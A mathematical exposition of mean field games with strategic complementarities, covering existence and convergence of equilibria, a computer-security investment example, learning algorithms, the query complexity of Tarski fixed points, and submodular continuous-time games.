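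The iteration can also fail when payoffs have no jump. Suppose the last quarter of players has a cost of exactly $1/2$ and the same payoff $s - c$ as the others. If indifferent players adopt, the response map is still $T$, and the upward iteration still converges to $1/2$, which is not a fixed point of $T$. If they stay out, the response to $1/2$ is $1/2$, so the limit is an equilibrium. An iteration that starts at the bottom should therefore use the lowest best responses, and one that starts at the top should use the highest.

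The same argument works in the dynamic game. Suppose that the payoff and the kernel are jointly continuous and the feasible actions are the same in every state, so that the objective $W(x,a,f)$ is continuous. Let the distributions $f_n$ increase to $f$. The lowest optimal actions $\underline{p}(f_n)(x)$ increase with $n$ and never exceed $\underline{p}(f)(x)$, so they converge to some action $b \leq \underline{p}(f)(x)$. For every action $a$,

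$$W\big(x, \underline{p}(f_n)(x), f_n\big) \geq W(x, a, f_n),$$

and taking limits gives $W(x,b,f) \geq W(x,a,f)$. So $b$ is optimal against $f$. It cannot be lower than the lowest optimal action, and therefore $b = \underline{p}(f)(x)$.

Along a decreasing sequence, the limit is still optimal, but it may not be the lowest optimal action. In the original two-state game, $\underline{p}$ prescribes acting only above the threshold of 0.425, so it is continuous as $m$ rises to the threshold but jumps as $m$ falls to it. A lemma in Adlakha and Johari's preprint states that $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are continuous in $f$ under joint continuity. The two-state game is a counterexample to this lemma, but the convergence result needs only one-sided continuity.

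It remains to show that the population also converges to an equilibrium, even though the strategy may jump as the player's own state changes. By the argument just given, $\underline{p}(f_n)(x)$ is continuous from the left in $x$. Let $h$ be any continuous nondecreasing function of the next state. Write $H_n(x)$ for its expected value when a player in state $x$ uses $\underline{p}(f_n)$ against $f_n$, and $H(x)$ for the corresponding value at the limit $f$. As $n$ grows, $H_n(x)$ rises to $H(x)$. For $n \geq m$,

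$$\int H_m \, df_n \;\leq\; \int H_n \, df_n \;\leq\; \int H \, df.$$

Since $H_m$ is nondecreasing and left-continuous, the first integral converges to $\int H_m \, df$ as $n$ grows. That limit approaches $\int H \, df$ as $m$ grows, so the middle integral also converges to $\int H \, df$. Hence one period of play starting from $f_n$ leads, in the limit, to the same distribution as one period starting from $f$. In the myopic learning dynamics, one period starting from $f_n$ leads to $f_{n+1}$, which converges to $f$. One period starting from $f$ therefore leads back to $f$, so $f$ is an equilibrium.

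In the abstract theorem of Dianetti and colleagues, the existence of an equilibrium requires the order conditions and a best response to every conjecture. Convergence also requires that costs be continuous along increasing and decreasing sequences of distributions, and that the cost not jump up in the limit when strategies and conjectures converge together.

### Strategies that one can integrate

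We compute the population's next distribution by integrating over players' current states, which requires the strategy to be measurable. An optimal strategy need not be measurable. If all actions are equally good in every state, every function from states to actions is optimal, including one that tells players to act exactly when their state lies in a non-measurable subset of $[0,1]$. If players' states are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, the share of players who act is then undefined.

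Adlakha and Johari assume countable noise to avoid such problems in dynamic programming. A player who starts from a given state and follows a given strategy can then reach only countably many states, so her expected payoff is a sum. The population's states may still be spread over an interval. Adlakha and Johari add that countable noise would be unnecessary if the payoff and kernel were continuous, because one could then consider only strategies that are continuous in the state. This claim is too strong, because with two actions an optimal strategy often has to jump at a cutoff.

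When states are numbers, the strategies that the proof uses are measurable because they are nondecreasing. If $\mu$ is nondecreasing, the states with $\mu(x) \geq c$ are all those above some cutoff, with or without the cutoff itself. Such a set is always measurable, so $\mu$ is too. The same reasoning applies to the value function and to the probability that the next state exceeds a given level. All the integrals in the proof are therefore well defined for $\overline{p}(f)$ and $\underline{p}(f)$, and if best actions exist, the countable-noise condition seems unnecessary. For games in which players react to others' actions, Adlakha and Johari assume joint continuity to get measurable strategies, but the two extreme strategies are measurable without it.

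With two state variables, monotone strategies may not be measurable. In the unit square, no two points on the line $x + y = 1$ are comparable, so a strategy is nondecreasing if it is 0 below the line, 1 above it and either 0 or 1, chosen arbitrarily, at each point on it. If the whole population is on the line, the share of players who act may again be undefined. For models with several state variables, Adlakha and Johari suggest joint continuity and Kleene's theorem. Markowsky's theorem would make continuity in $f$ unnecessary for existence, but continuity in the state and action would still be useful because, with a fixed action set, it makes each component of the lowest optimal action lower semicontinuous in the state, and hence measurable.

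### The requirements side by side

The table assumes that states and actions are numbers from closed and bounded sets.

| Step | Requirement | What can fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| A highest and a lowest optimal action exist | The objective is upper semicontinuous in the action | The player approaches the value 4 but never attains it |
| Optimal actions rise with the state and the population distribution | Supermodularity and increasing differences, with no continuity in the distribution | Higher conjectures can lead to lower actions |
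| The population's next distribution is defined | A measurable strategy, which every nondecreasing strategy is | The share of players who act may be undefined |
| The strategy has an invariant distribution | A monotone kernel or a continuous one | All mass drifts towards 0, but 0 leads back to 1 |
| The response map has a fixed point | Monotonicity, with no continuity in the distribution | If the jump in payoffs is reversed, there is no equilibrium even with randomisation |
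| Iteration from the bottom reaches the least equilibrium | Lowest best responses, and continuity along increasing sequences | The shares approach $1/2$, but the only equilibrium is 1 |

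## Investment in computer security: finding the equilibria and moving them

Adlakha and Johari's leading example is a cluster of computers whose owners invest in security. A computer's state $x$ is its security level. The level tends to fall as software ages, and an investment $a$ raises it at a cost $c(a)$. A computer at level $x$ becomes infected through its own weakness with probability $p(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. In each period it also exchanges data with one other randomly chosen computer and may catch an infection from it.

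### Why safer neighbours raise the return to protection

The chance of catching an infection from the other computer is the average of $p$ over the population, $\eta(f) = \int p(y)\, f(dy)$. If an infection costs 1, the expected payoff before investment costs is

$$v(x,f) = -p(x) - (1-p(x))\,\eta(f) = -1 + (1-p(x))(1-\eta(f)).$$

A computer stays clean only if it escapes both dangers. Raising its level from $x$ to $x'$ is therefore worth

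$$\big[p(x) - p(x')\big]\,\big(1-\eta(f)\big).$$

A higher population distribution lowers $\eta$, so this gain rises, and $v$ has increasing differences in $x$ and $f$. (Adlakha and Johari call $\eta$ the "average security level", although it falls as computers become safer.)

In their computations, $1-p(x) = 0.05x/(1+0.05x)$, which is 0 at level 0, 0.5 at level 20 and about 0.714 at level 50. Moving from level 20 to level 50 is worth 0.107 per period if all other computers are at level 20, 0.153 if they are at level 50, and nothing if they are at level 0, because then the computer will catch an infection anyway.

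The complementarity depends on the model's assumption that protection guards against direct attacks but not against infections from other computers. If instead all infections came from other computers and protection could block them, the chance of infection would be $p(x)\,\eta(f)$. The gain from raising protection from $x$ to $x'$ would then be $[p(x)-p(x')]\,\eta(f)$, which falls as others become safer. Owners would rely on their neighbours' protection, as people may do with vaccination, and the existence proof would not apply.

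### Choosing a target level instead of an investment

The natural rule sets the next security level to $x + a$ plus some noise, kept within the limits of the scale. As the proof of existence showed, this rule violates the condition on the kernel, which requires the expected value of every nondecreasing function of the next state to have increasing differences in $x$ and $a$. A function of $x + a$ has increasing differences only if it is convex, and in the security game the relevant function usually is not. Extra protection matters less to a computer that is already safe, so a higher level can lower the return to investing.

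Adlakha and Johari solve this by changing what the player chooses. Let her choose the target $h = x + a$, which they call the *kernel parameter*, and pay whatever investment it takes to get there. The current payoff becomes

$$v(x,f) - c(h-x).$$

The next state now depends on $h$ and the noise but not on $x$, so the kernel cannot violate supermodularity in $(x,h)$. The interaction between $x$ and $h$ now appears in the cost, which is convex, so raising the target costs less from a higher level. If $c(a) = a^2$, for example, raising the target from 5 to 6 costs $16-9=7$ from level 2 but only $4-1=3$ from level 4. The payoff is therefore supermodular in $(x,h)$.

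The conditions on feasible choices also hold. If investments range from 0 to $\overline{a}$, the feasible targets range from $x$ to $x+\overline{a}$, and both endpoints rise with $x$. The highest current payoff is $v(x,f)-c(0)$, which is nondecreasing in $x$.

The same change of variable works for all *separable* games that meet these conditions. The payoff is a utility $v(x,f)$ minus a nondecreasing, convex cost $c(a)$, and every state has the same interval of actions. The utility is nondecreasing in $x$ and has increasing differences in $x$ and $f$. The kernel depends on $x$ and $a$ only through a number $h(x,a)$, which is nondecreasing in both, supermodular, and concave in $a$. A higher $h$ or $f$ must make high states more likely, and the kernel must have stochastically increasing differences in $h$ and $f$. Another of Adlakha and Johari's examples is a film site whose members rate films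 to improve their profiles. A good profile is worth more when other members' profiles are good, because the site bases its recommendations on similar members.

If the kernel does not depend on $f$, the utility need not be nondecreasing in $x$. The existence proof used that assumption because a higher $f$ could change both the value of a high state and an action's effect on the chance of reaching it, but here it changes only the value.

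After the change of variable, the target rises with the state, but the investment itself may fall. If each unit of investment costs $c$, the part of the objective that depends on the target $h$ is $-ch$ plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This part does not depend on the current state $x$, so the best target is the same for every computer that can reach it. With a target of 10, a computer at level 3 invests 7 and one at level 8 invests 2.

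### Two ways up from the bottom

Both ways of computing the least equilibrium start with everyone in the lowest state, $f_0$. One applies the response map, $f_{n+1} = \underline{\Phi}(f_n)$, and needs an invariant distribution in every round. The other is myopic learning, in which players treat the current distribution $g_n$ as permanent, so that the next one is

$$g_{n+1} = \underline{R}(g_n), \qquad \underline{R}(g) = Q_{\underline{p}(g),\,g}(g).$$

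Adlakha and Johari prefer myopic learning as a description of behaviour, because it is hard to imagine an owner working out the long-run distribution that everyone's current strategy would produce before choosing her own. Engineers use a similar procedure called model predictive control: they make a long-term plan, carry out its first step and then plan again. If learning starts from the lowest state, which can represent a network just before a new security technology arrives, the sequence traces the technology's adoption.

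Both sequences rise. The distribution $g_0 = f_0$ lies below every other, so $g_0 \leq g_1$. Since $\underline{R}$ is monotone, applying it repeatedly to this inequality gives $g_1 \leq g_2 \leq \dots$, and the strategies $\underline{p}(g_n)$ rise too. The same argument works for $\underline{\Phi}$.

Both sequences stay below every equilibrium. If $f$ is an equilibrium distribution, then $\underline{R}(f) \leq f$ and $\underline{\Phi}(f) \leq f$, by the earlier one-period comparison of strategies with the order reversed. If $g_n \leq f$, then $g_{n+1} = \underline{R}(g_n) \leq \underline{R}(f) \leq f$. Since $g_0 \leq f$, every $g_n$ lies below $f$, and the same induction applies to the distributions $f_n$. Given continuity along increasing sequences, both limits are equilibria. Since both lie below every equilibrium, they both equal the least equilibrium.

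After the same number of rounds, the response map is always at least as far along as one-period play, but each of its rounds takes more work. To prove the first claim, suppose that $g_n \leq f_n$. Because $f_n \leq \underline{\Phi}(f_n)$, one period of play takes $f_n$ no higher than the invariant distribution $\underline{\Phi}(f_n)$. Hence $g_{n+1} \leq \underline{R}(f_n) \leq \underline{\Phi}(f_n) = f_{n+1}$.

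In the two-state game, a share $m$ becomes $0.1 + \tfrac{8}{15}m$ after one period if nobody acts and $0.1 + \tfrac{4}{15} + \tfrac{8}{15}m$ if everybody does. Players act when $m$ is above 0.425.

| Round | Myopic learning from $m=0$ | Response map from $m=0$ | Myopic learning from $m=1$ | Response map from $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.186 | 0.847 | 0.814 |
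| 3 | 0.182 | 0.204 | 0.818 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.211 | 0.803 | 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| Limit | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Each round of myopic learning multiplies the distance to the limit by $8/15$, and each iteration of the response map multiplies it by $4/11$. Players who start at the bottom never reach the high equilibrium, because acting is not worthwhile at any share they observe.

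A population that starts anywhere else stays between the sequence that starts at the bottom and the one that starts at the top, however its members break ties. Therefore, if the least and greatest equilibria are the same, myopic learning converges to that equilibrium from every starting point.

### Cheaper protection

Suppose a parameter $\theta$ makes high states and actions more attractive. Adlakha and Johari assume that the payoff and the kernel have increasing differences in $(x,a,f)$ and $\theta$, and the kernel is stochastically nondecreasing in $\theta$. They prove that the least and greatest equilibria then rise with $\theta$.

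The proof treats $\theta$ the same way as $f$. A higher $\theta$ raises the gain from being in a higher state, so it raises the highest and lowest optimal actions against every conjecture. The maps $\overline{\Phi}$ and $\underline{\Phi}$ therefore rise at every point, and their greatest and least fixed points rise too, for the same reason that the extreme invariant distributions did.

In the two-state game, lowering the action cost $c$ far enough from its value so far, 0.45, removes the low equilibrium. When a share $m$ of the players is in state 1, acting is worthwhile if $c \leq 0.24(1+m)/0.76$. The right-hand side is about 0.383 at the low equilibrium, $m = 3/14$, and about 0.564 at the high equilibrium, $m = 11/14$. If the cost is below 0.383, the low equilibrium disappears, because acting is worthwhile even when only 3/14 of the players are in state 1. If the cost is above 0.564, the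 high equilibrium disappears. Between these values both exist, and small changes in the cost do not move them. As the cost falls past 0.383, the least equilibrium jumps from 0.214 to 0.786.

A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect. Suppose the population is at the low equilibrium and a subsidy of 0.07 lowers the cost to 0.38 for one period. Everybody acts, and the share rises to 0.481. This is above 0.425, so acting is now worthwhile even at the full cost, and myopic players continue to the high equilibrium without further subsidy.

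The theorem covers only the extreme equilibria. The middle equilibrium, in which players randomise, lies at the share that leaves them indifferent, $m = (0.76/0.24)\,c - 1$. It moves in the opposite direction, falling from 0.425 to about 0.267 when the cost falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

In the security game, the theorem directly covers a rebate proportional to a computer's security level, one of Adlakha and Johari's examples. Covering a lower investment cost takes another step. After the change of variable, the payoff is $v(x,f) - c\,(h-x)$. Lowering $c$ makes high targets more attractive, but it makes an existing level less valuable because that level would be cheaper to replace. The payoff therefore has increasing differences in $h$ and $-c$ but not in $x$ and $-c$.

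One can fix this by changing when the saving counts. A computer that starts tomorrow at level $x'$ saves $cx'$ on tomorrow's investment. Credit the discounted expected saving to today's choice of target. Apart from a constant that depends on the initial level, each period's payoff becomes

$$v(x,f) - c\,\big(h - \beta\, e(h)\big),$$

where $e(h)$ is the expected next level. Raising $h$ by one raises $e(h)$ by at most one, so the bracket increases with $h$. The cost now multiplies a function of the target alone, and a lower cost can only favour higher targets. The kernel does not depend on $f$ or $c$, so the proof does not need the value to be nondecreasing in $x$. The least and greatest equilibria therefore do rise when investment becomes cheaper.

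### The computed equilibria

Adlakha and Johari computed equilibria for security levels from 0 to 50, whole-number investments from 0 to 25 and a discount factor of 0.75. They ran 1,000 rounds of myopic learning from level 0, which took eight to ten minutes on a desktop computer. When they raised the cost per unit of investment from 0.005 to 0.01 and then to 0.05, the population shifted towards lower security levels.

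They also varied the noise, which raises or lowers a computer's level by 1 or leaves it unchanged. The chance of no change was always 0.2. The chance of a fall was 0.4, 0.45 or 0.5, and the chance of a rise was 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3, respectively. Even a small downward drift concentrated the population at low levels.

Much of that shift would occur without any change in behaviour. If nobody invested, balanced noise would eventually spread the population evenly over all 51 levels, with a mean level of 25. With the other two noise distributions, the long-run share at each level would be $7/9$ or $3/5$ of the share at the level below, and the mean level would be 3.5 or 1.5.

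The theorem on parameters does not cover this change, because better noise can reduce the need to invest. Suppose an owner wants her computer to be at level 10 or above. Raising her target from 10 to 11 removes the risk of slipping to 9. That risk is 0.5 under the worst noise and 0.4 under the best, so the extra unit is worth less when the noise improves.

In another computation, the computers differed in how strongly others affected them. The payoff was $-p(x) - \delta\,(1-p(x))\,\eta(f) - ca$, where the interaction strength $\delta$ was 0.1 for weakly connected computers and 0.9 for strongly connected ones. The gain from a higher security level is then proportional to $1-\delta\eta(f)$, which at $\eta = 0.5$ is 0.95 for weakly connected computers and 0.55 for strongly connected ones. When all computers were strongly connected, the mean security level was low. Making even a small fraction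 weakly connected raised it, since the owners of those computers invest more and their safer computers make investment more attractive to the rest.

Adlakha and Johari took the distribution after 1,000 rounds as the equilibrium because it differed from the previous round's by less than 0.0005 in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Such a small change is weak evidence of equilibrium when the population adjusts slowly. With balanced noise and no investment, the slowest-decaying part of the deviation from the long-run distribution shrinks by only about 0.15 per cent per round, so a distribution that changes by 0.0005 in one round could still be about 0.3 away from the long-run distribution.

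### Learning when the model is unknown

Myopic learning requires players to know the payoff and the kernel. Lee and colleagues (2021) replace the kernel with samples. Their players follow trembling-hand strategies, so the samples cover all actions.

With a known model, their algorithm is myopic learning with trembles. In each round it computes the value $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the best trembling-hand strategy afterwards. It then moves the population forward by one period. Three other algorithms estimate what the model would have supplied:

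- The model-free algorithm uses a simulator. It updates $Q$ after every simulated transition, a method called Q-learning, and estimates the next distribution by sampling.
- The model-based algorithm draws a fixed number of next states for each state and action, estimates the kernel from them and computes $Q$ from the estimate.
- The online algorithm needs no simulator, because it pools the experience of all players in the population. The strategy lags one period behind the distribution. Players leave at random, and newcomers in random states replace them, which keeps all states in the data.

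The convergence proof for the known model starts from the lowest distribution. Like Adlakha and Johari's lemma, it wrongly assumes that the optimal strategy is continuous in the distribution. In both cases, continuity of the payoff and the kernel is enough to prove the result.

The sample bounds are large. In the model-based algorithm, the number of samples per state and action grows with $B^2/\bar\epsilon^2$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the desired accuracy and $B = K^{k_0+1}$. Here $k_0$ is the number of rounds the known-model algorithm needs, and $K$ bounds how much an error can grow in one round. If $K = 2$ and $k_0 = 20$, then $B^2 = 2^{42}$, or more than 4 trillion. No formula gives $k_0$, because convergence follows from order rather than from a contraction. Lee and colleagues remove the dependence on $k_0$ by assuming that the population update is a contraction, but then there can be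 only one equilibrium.

The bounds also assume that a small error in $Q$ causes only a small change in the transition probabilities. This assumption fails near a tie between two actions, where a tiny error switches the main action and changes the probabilities by a fixed amount. The problem does not arise if the algorithm stays away from ties. In the two-state game, myopic learning that starts from 0 never exceeds 0.214, while the tie is at 0.425, so moderately accurate estimates give exactly the right strategy.

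Lee and colleagues tested the three learning algorithms on a model of infection with 25 health levels and five preventive actions. With 1,000 simulated players, all three reached the same distribution. Average health ended lower under two alternatives, one in which players ignored everyone else and one in which they tracked the average state of a fixed sample of 512 players.

This model does not satisfy the paper's definition of complementarity. An infection can lower a player's health, and it is less likely when the population is healthier. If a player raises $x+a$ from 1 to 2, this improves her chance of having health of at least 1 next period only if she becomes infected. The gain therefore falls as the population becomes healthier, but the definition requires such gains not to fall. The paper's other test concerns workers on an online platform whose payoff includes the average quality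 of all workers. That average is a separate term in the payoff and does not affect the transitions, so a worker's best strategy is the same whatever the others do. The experiments show that the algorithms can learn from samples, but do not test the algorithms on a game with several equilibria.

More recent convergence results concern games in which players choose when to stop. *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* gives a learning sequence that increases to the least equilibrium. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that fictitious play converges under supermodularity. In fictitious play, players respond to the average of past distributions instead of the latest one.

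### How many evaluations an equilibrium can take

In the security game, other computers matter only through the number $s = 1-\eta(f)$, the chance that a random contact does not pass on an infection. Let $\psi(s)$ be the new value of this number when all computers use the highest optimal strategy against $s$ and the population has that strategy's greatest invariant distribution. Because $\psi$ is monotone, if $\psi(0.5) \geq 0.5$ then it maps the interval from 0.5 to 1 into itself, so that interval contains an equilibrium. Otherwise there is one between 0 and 0.5. Repeating the test at the midpoint halves the interval each time, so ten evaluations of $\psi$ locate an equilibrium to within 0.001. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (2025) studies algorithms for games in which players interact through only a few such numbers.

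Bisection does not always find the least equilibrium, and finding it can take far longer. Suppose that a map on the levels 1 to $n$ moves every level up by one, except that $n$ stays fixed and one other level may also stay fixed. The map is monotone in both cases. The only way to detect the other fixed level is to evaluate the map there, so finding the least fixed point can require trying almost every level.

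With several numbers, even finding some fixed point becomes harder. At the midpoint, the map may raise one coordinate and lower another, so we can't tell which half to keep. We can instead hold the last coordinate constant, find a fixed point in the others, and then choose a half by checking which way the map moves the last coordinate. For $k$ coordinates with $n$ levels each, this nested search takes on the order of $(\log n)^k$ evaluations. Iteration from the bottom takes at most about $nk$, since every round before the last raises at least one coordinate.

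In October 2026 the known bounds improved sharply. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, gave an algorithm that needs on the order of

$$5^k (\log n)^{\lceil \log k \rceil}$$

evaluations for $k \geq 3$, with logarithms to base 2. They also proved that the exponent of $\log n$ has to grow in proportion to $\log k$, even for randomised algorithms and maps with a unique fixed point. No algorithm can therefore manage with a number of evaluations that is polynomial in both $k$ and $\log n$.

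Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, independently proved that a deterministic algorithm can need on the order of $(\log n)^3$ evaluations with nine coordinates. Their construction hides a threshold in a list. To learn whether a position lies above or below the threshold, the algorithm must find the fixed point of a smaller map attached to that position. The number of evaluations needed for each smaller search is therefore multiplied by the number of positions the algorithm must check. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is $\Omega(\log^3 n)$-Hard*, obtained the same bound with six coordinates, where it matches the new algorithm.

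These bounds apply to algorithms that can only evaluate the map. An algorithm that can also read the map's formula might do better, but Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, showed that it cannot run in polynomial time if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds. An AI model, ChatGPT 6-Astra, found the first version of their argument, which was more complicated. For contractions, however, polynomially many evaluations are enough, as Chen and colleagues note, and *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) gives a quasipolynomial bound on the running time when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

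These results describe the worst case over monotone maps. Finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is as hard in general as finding a Tarski fixed point, but a particular mean field game may be much easier, as the security game is. The new algorithm is faster than iteration from the bottom when there are few coordinates and each can take very many values. A distribution over 51 security levels has 50 coordinates, its free cumulative probabilities. If we round each to one of 1,000 values, iteration takes at most about 50,000 rounds, whereas the factor $5^{50}$ alone in the new algorithm's bound is about $10^{35}$.

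## Steering towards a target by a deadline: diffusions and paths of distributions

The equilibria of the discounted game and the security game were steady states. When a population has a starting point and a deadline, the equilibrium is a path of distributions, as it was for the workshops that closed after date 2. *Submodular Mean Field Games* studies such games in continuous time, with each player steering a randomly moving state until a final date $T$. The existence proof again uses Tarski's theorem, but it compares whole trajectories rather than using Topkis's theorem to compare best actions state by state.

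### A target that depends on the crowd

One of the preprint's examples has a simple solution if we leave out the random shocks. Every player starts at position $x_0$ at time 0 and chooses her speed $a$ until time 1. She minimizes the integral of $a^2/2$ over this period plus the squared distance between her position at time 1 and a target $c$. The target is 1 if the population's mean position at time 1 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

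Because the cost of effort is convex, the cheapest way to cover a distance is at constant speed. Ending at $x$ therefore costs

$$\tfrac12 (x-x_0)^2 + (x-c)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = (x_0+2c)/3$.

Let $x_0 = -1$. Players who expect the target to be 0 end at $-1/3$, so the mean is negative and the target is 0. Players who expect the target to be 1 end at $1/3$, so the mean is positive and the target is 1. Both are equilibria. The lowest attainable cost for target $c$ is $(c-x_0)^2/3$, so each player's cost is $1/3$ in the low equilibrium and $4/3$ in the high one. The low equilibrium exists for every $x_0 < 0$ and the high one for every $x_0 \geq -2$.

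Suppose the rule is reversed, so that the target is 1 if the mean is negative and 0 otherwise. Starting from $-1$, players who expect the target 1 end at $1/3$, which makes the target 0. Players who expect 0 end at $-1/3$, which makes it 1. Each conjecture has exactly one best response, so randomisation does not help, and the game has no equilibrium.

### The model with noise

In the general model, a player's state follows

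$$dX_t = b(t,X_t,\alpha_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t, \qquad X_0 = \xi.$$

Over a short interval $dt$, the state drifts by $b\,dt$, which depends on her control $\alpha_t$, and receives a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $\sigma_t\sqrt{dt}$. ($W$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous process with independent, normally distributed increments.) The volatility $\sigma_t$ may vary over time and may be zero, but it must not depend on the state or the control. Given a path $m$ of population distributions, the player minimises

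$$J(\alpha,m) = E\left[\int_0^T \big(f(t,X_t,m_t) + \ell(t,X_t,\alpha_t)\big)\,dt + g(X_T,m_T)\right].$$

The population affects $f$ and $g$ but neither the dynamics nor the cost of effort $\ell$. Assume for now that the player has exactly one optimal control against each path $m$. The response map $\Phi$ then takes $m$ to the path of distributions of her state under that control.

### Two distributions that enclose every response

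To stop mass from running off to infinity, which would leave the lattice incomplete, suppose there is a constant $C$ such that $E[X_t^2] \leq C$ at every date, whatever path the player expects. Then by Markov's inequality

$$P(X_t > s) \leq \frac{C}{s^2} \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Let $\mu^{\max}$ be the distribution that has no mass below $\sqrt{C}$ and meets this bound with equality from $\sqrt{C}$ upwards. With $C = 4$, for example, it puts all its mass above 2, a quarter above 4 and 4 per cent above 10. It dominates the distribution of every optimal state at every date, and its mirror image, $\mu^{\min}$, lies below all of these distributions. Any increasing, unbounded function of $|X_t|$ can replace the square.

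The paths that stay between $\mu^{\min}$ and $\mu^{\max}$ form a complete lattice, which $\Phi$ maps into itself. To find the countable subset that, as noted earlier, has the same supremum as a whole set of paths, the preprint scores each path by the time integral of the average of $\arctan x$ under $m_t$. It takes countable families of paths whose suprema have scores approaching the highest possible, and combines them into one countable family whose supremum has the highest possible score. Adding another path cannot raise this score, so that path must already lie below the supremum.

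Without a uniform bound, a monotone response map can fail to have a fixed point. If the target in the example is instead $3/2$ times the population's mean, players who start at $x_0=-1$ and expect the mean $y$ end at $y - 1/3$, which is always lower than they expected. If speeds cannot exceed $A$, there is an equilibrium in which everyone moves down at full speed and ends at $-1-A$. The preprint cites a similar counterexample by Daniel Lacker and restricts its linear-quadratic games to bounded controls. It also bounds the controls in the example with the jump, but this seems unnecessary because the target there is always 0 or 1. The cost of standing still therefore has a bound that does not depend on the conjecture, which limits how much effort can be optimal.

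### The higher of two trajectories

Suppose two controls produce the trajectories $X$ and $X'$ under the same shocks. A third control produces their maximum, $X \vee X'$. At each moment it copies the control of the higher trajectory, and when the two meet it copies the control that gives the larger drift. Since both trajectories receive the same shocks, their difference changes only through their drifts, so switching at a crossing adds no extra term to the dynamics of the maximum.

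This would fail if players could choose their volatility. Let one trajectory be $W$ and the other stay at 0. Neither has any drift, but their maximum has mean $\sqrt{t/(2\pi)}$, which rises over time, so no control without drift can produce this maximum.

Copying the other control at each moment produces the minimum, $X \wedge X'$. At every moment the maximum and the minimum occupy the same two positions as $X$ and $X'$, with the same controls. Writing $J(X,m)$ for the cost of the control that produces $X$, we therefore have

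$$J(X \vee X', m) + J(X \wedge X', m) = J(X,m) + J(X',m).$$

### Submodular costs and the existence theorem

The order condition concerns $f$ and $g$. For $\varphi$ equal to either of them, and for all $x \leq x'$ and $\mu \leq \mu'$,

$$\varphi(x',\mu') - \varphi(x,\mu') \leq \varphi(x',\mu) - \varphi(x,\mu).$$

Moving up thus adds less to a player's cost, or reduces it more, when the population's states are higher. In the steering example, moving up from $x$ to $x'$ changes the final cost by $x'^2 - x^2 - 2c(x'-x)$. This change falls as $c$ rises, and $c$ never falls when the mean rises, so the condition holds. It also holds if players meet at random and the cost is the squared distance between their states.

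Take two paths $m \leq m'$ with optimal trajectories $X$ and $X'$. Then

$$0 \leq J(X \vee X',m') - J(X',m') = J(X,m') - J(X \wedge X',m') \leq J(X,m) - J(X \wedge X',m) \leq 0.$$

The outer inequalities hold because $X'$ is optimal against $m'$ and $X$ is optimal against $m$. The equality follows from the identity for maxima and minima, and the middle inequality follows from submodularity. All the terms are therefore zero, and $X \wedge X'$ is also optimal against $m$. Since the optimum is unique, $X \wedge X' = X$, so $X \leq X'$ at every date and for almost every realisation of the shocks. The response map is therefore monotone, and the equilibria form a nonempty complete lattice by Tarski's theorem.

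Like the proof for separable games whose kernel does not depend on the population, this proof does not assume that higher states are valuable. The assumption returns when the population affects the dynamics. In one of the preprint's extensions, a higher population makes every player's state grow faster, so her effort has a larger effect on her state. This strengthens her incentive to move up only if a higher state lowers her cost, which the preprint assumes.

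If a player can have several optimal controls, the preprint uses relaxed controls, applies the argument to the lowest and highest responses, and states that the equilibria still form a lattice. But the 2022 framework of Dianetti and colleagues guarantees only a least and a greatest equilibrium in general, and a complete lattice only when best responses are unique. The lower of two optimal trajectories is still optimal, but its distribution can lie strictly below the infimum of their two distributions. Suppose one trajectory ends at $1$ if a coin lands heads and $-1$ if it lands tails, and another does the opposite. Both have the same distribution, but their minimum always ends at $-1$. The argument therefore doesn't show that the infimum of two responses is itself a response.

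Iterating the response map from the lowest path gives an increasing sequence of trajectories. To show that the limit is an equilibrium, the preprint assumes that $f$ and $g$ are jointly continuous in the state and the distribution. With ordinary controls, it also assumes a compact control set, constant volatility, a convex cost of effort and a drift that is linear in the state and the control. The trajectories converge because they are increasing, but the controls may switch back and forth ever faster, and only their averages converge, along a subsequence. Because the drift is linear, averaging the controls also averages the trajectories, and because the cost of effort is convex, averaging does not raise it. With relaxed controls, the proof works without linearity and convexity but still requires continuity. But iteration can converge without continuity. In the steering example, it reaches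 an equilibrium in one round from either the lowest or the highest path, despite the jump.

### Lasry–Lions monotonicity

Most uniqueness results for mean field games rely on a condition due to Lasry and Lions. It requires that

$$\int \big(\varphi(x,\mu') - \varphi(x,\mu)\big)\,(\mu'-\mu)(dx) \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } \mu, \mu'.$$

On average, costs must rise where the population has grown, which encourages players to spread out. For example, if the cost of a location is the density of players there, the integrand is the squared difference between the two densities, so the integral is never negative.

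To see why the condition gives uniqueness, suppose that two equilibria $m$ and $m'$ have different optimal trajectories $X$ and $X'$. Since best responses are unique, $J(X,m) < J(X',m)$ and $J(X',m') < J(X,m')$. Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\big[J(X',m') - J(X',m)\big] - \big[J(X,m') - J(X,m)\big] < 0.$$

The costs of effort cancel. Since $X$ has the distributions $m$ and $X'$ has the distributions $m'$, the rest equals the Lasry–Lions integral for $f$, added up over time, plus the integral for $g$ at the deadline. Neither integral can be negative, which is a contradiction.

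Submodularity means that $\varphi(\cdot,\mu') - \varphi(\cdot,\mu)$ is nonincreasing in $x$ whenever $\mu'$ dominates $\mu$. This difference then has an average under $\mu'$ no larger than its average under $\mu$, so the Lasry–Lions integral is at most zero whenever one distribution dominates the other. A cost can therefore satisfy both submodularity and Lasry–Lions monotonicity only if the integral is zero for all such pairs, as it is when the cost is the sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $\mu$.

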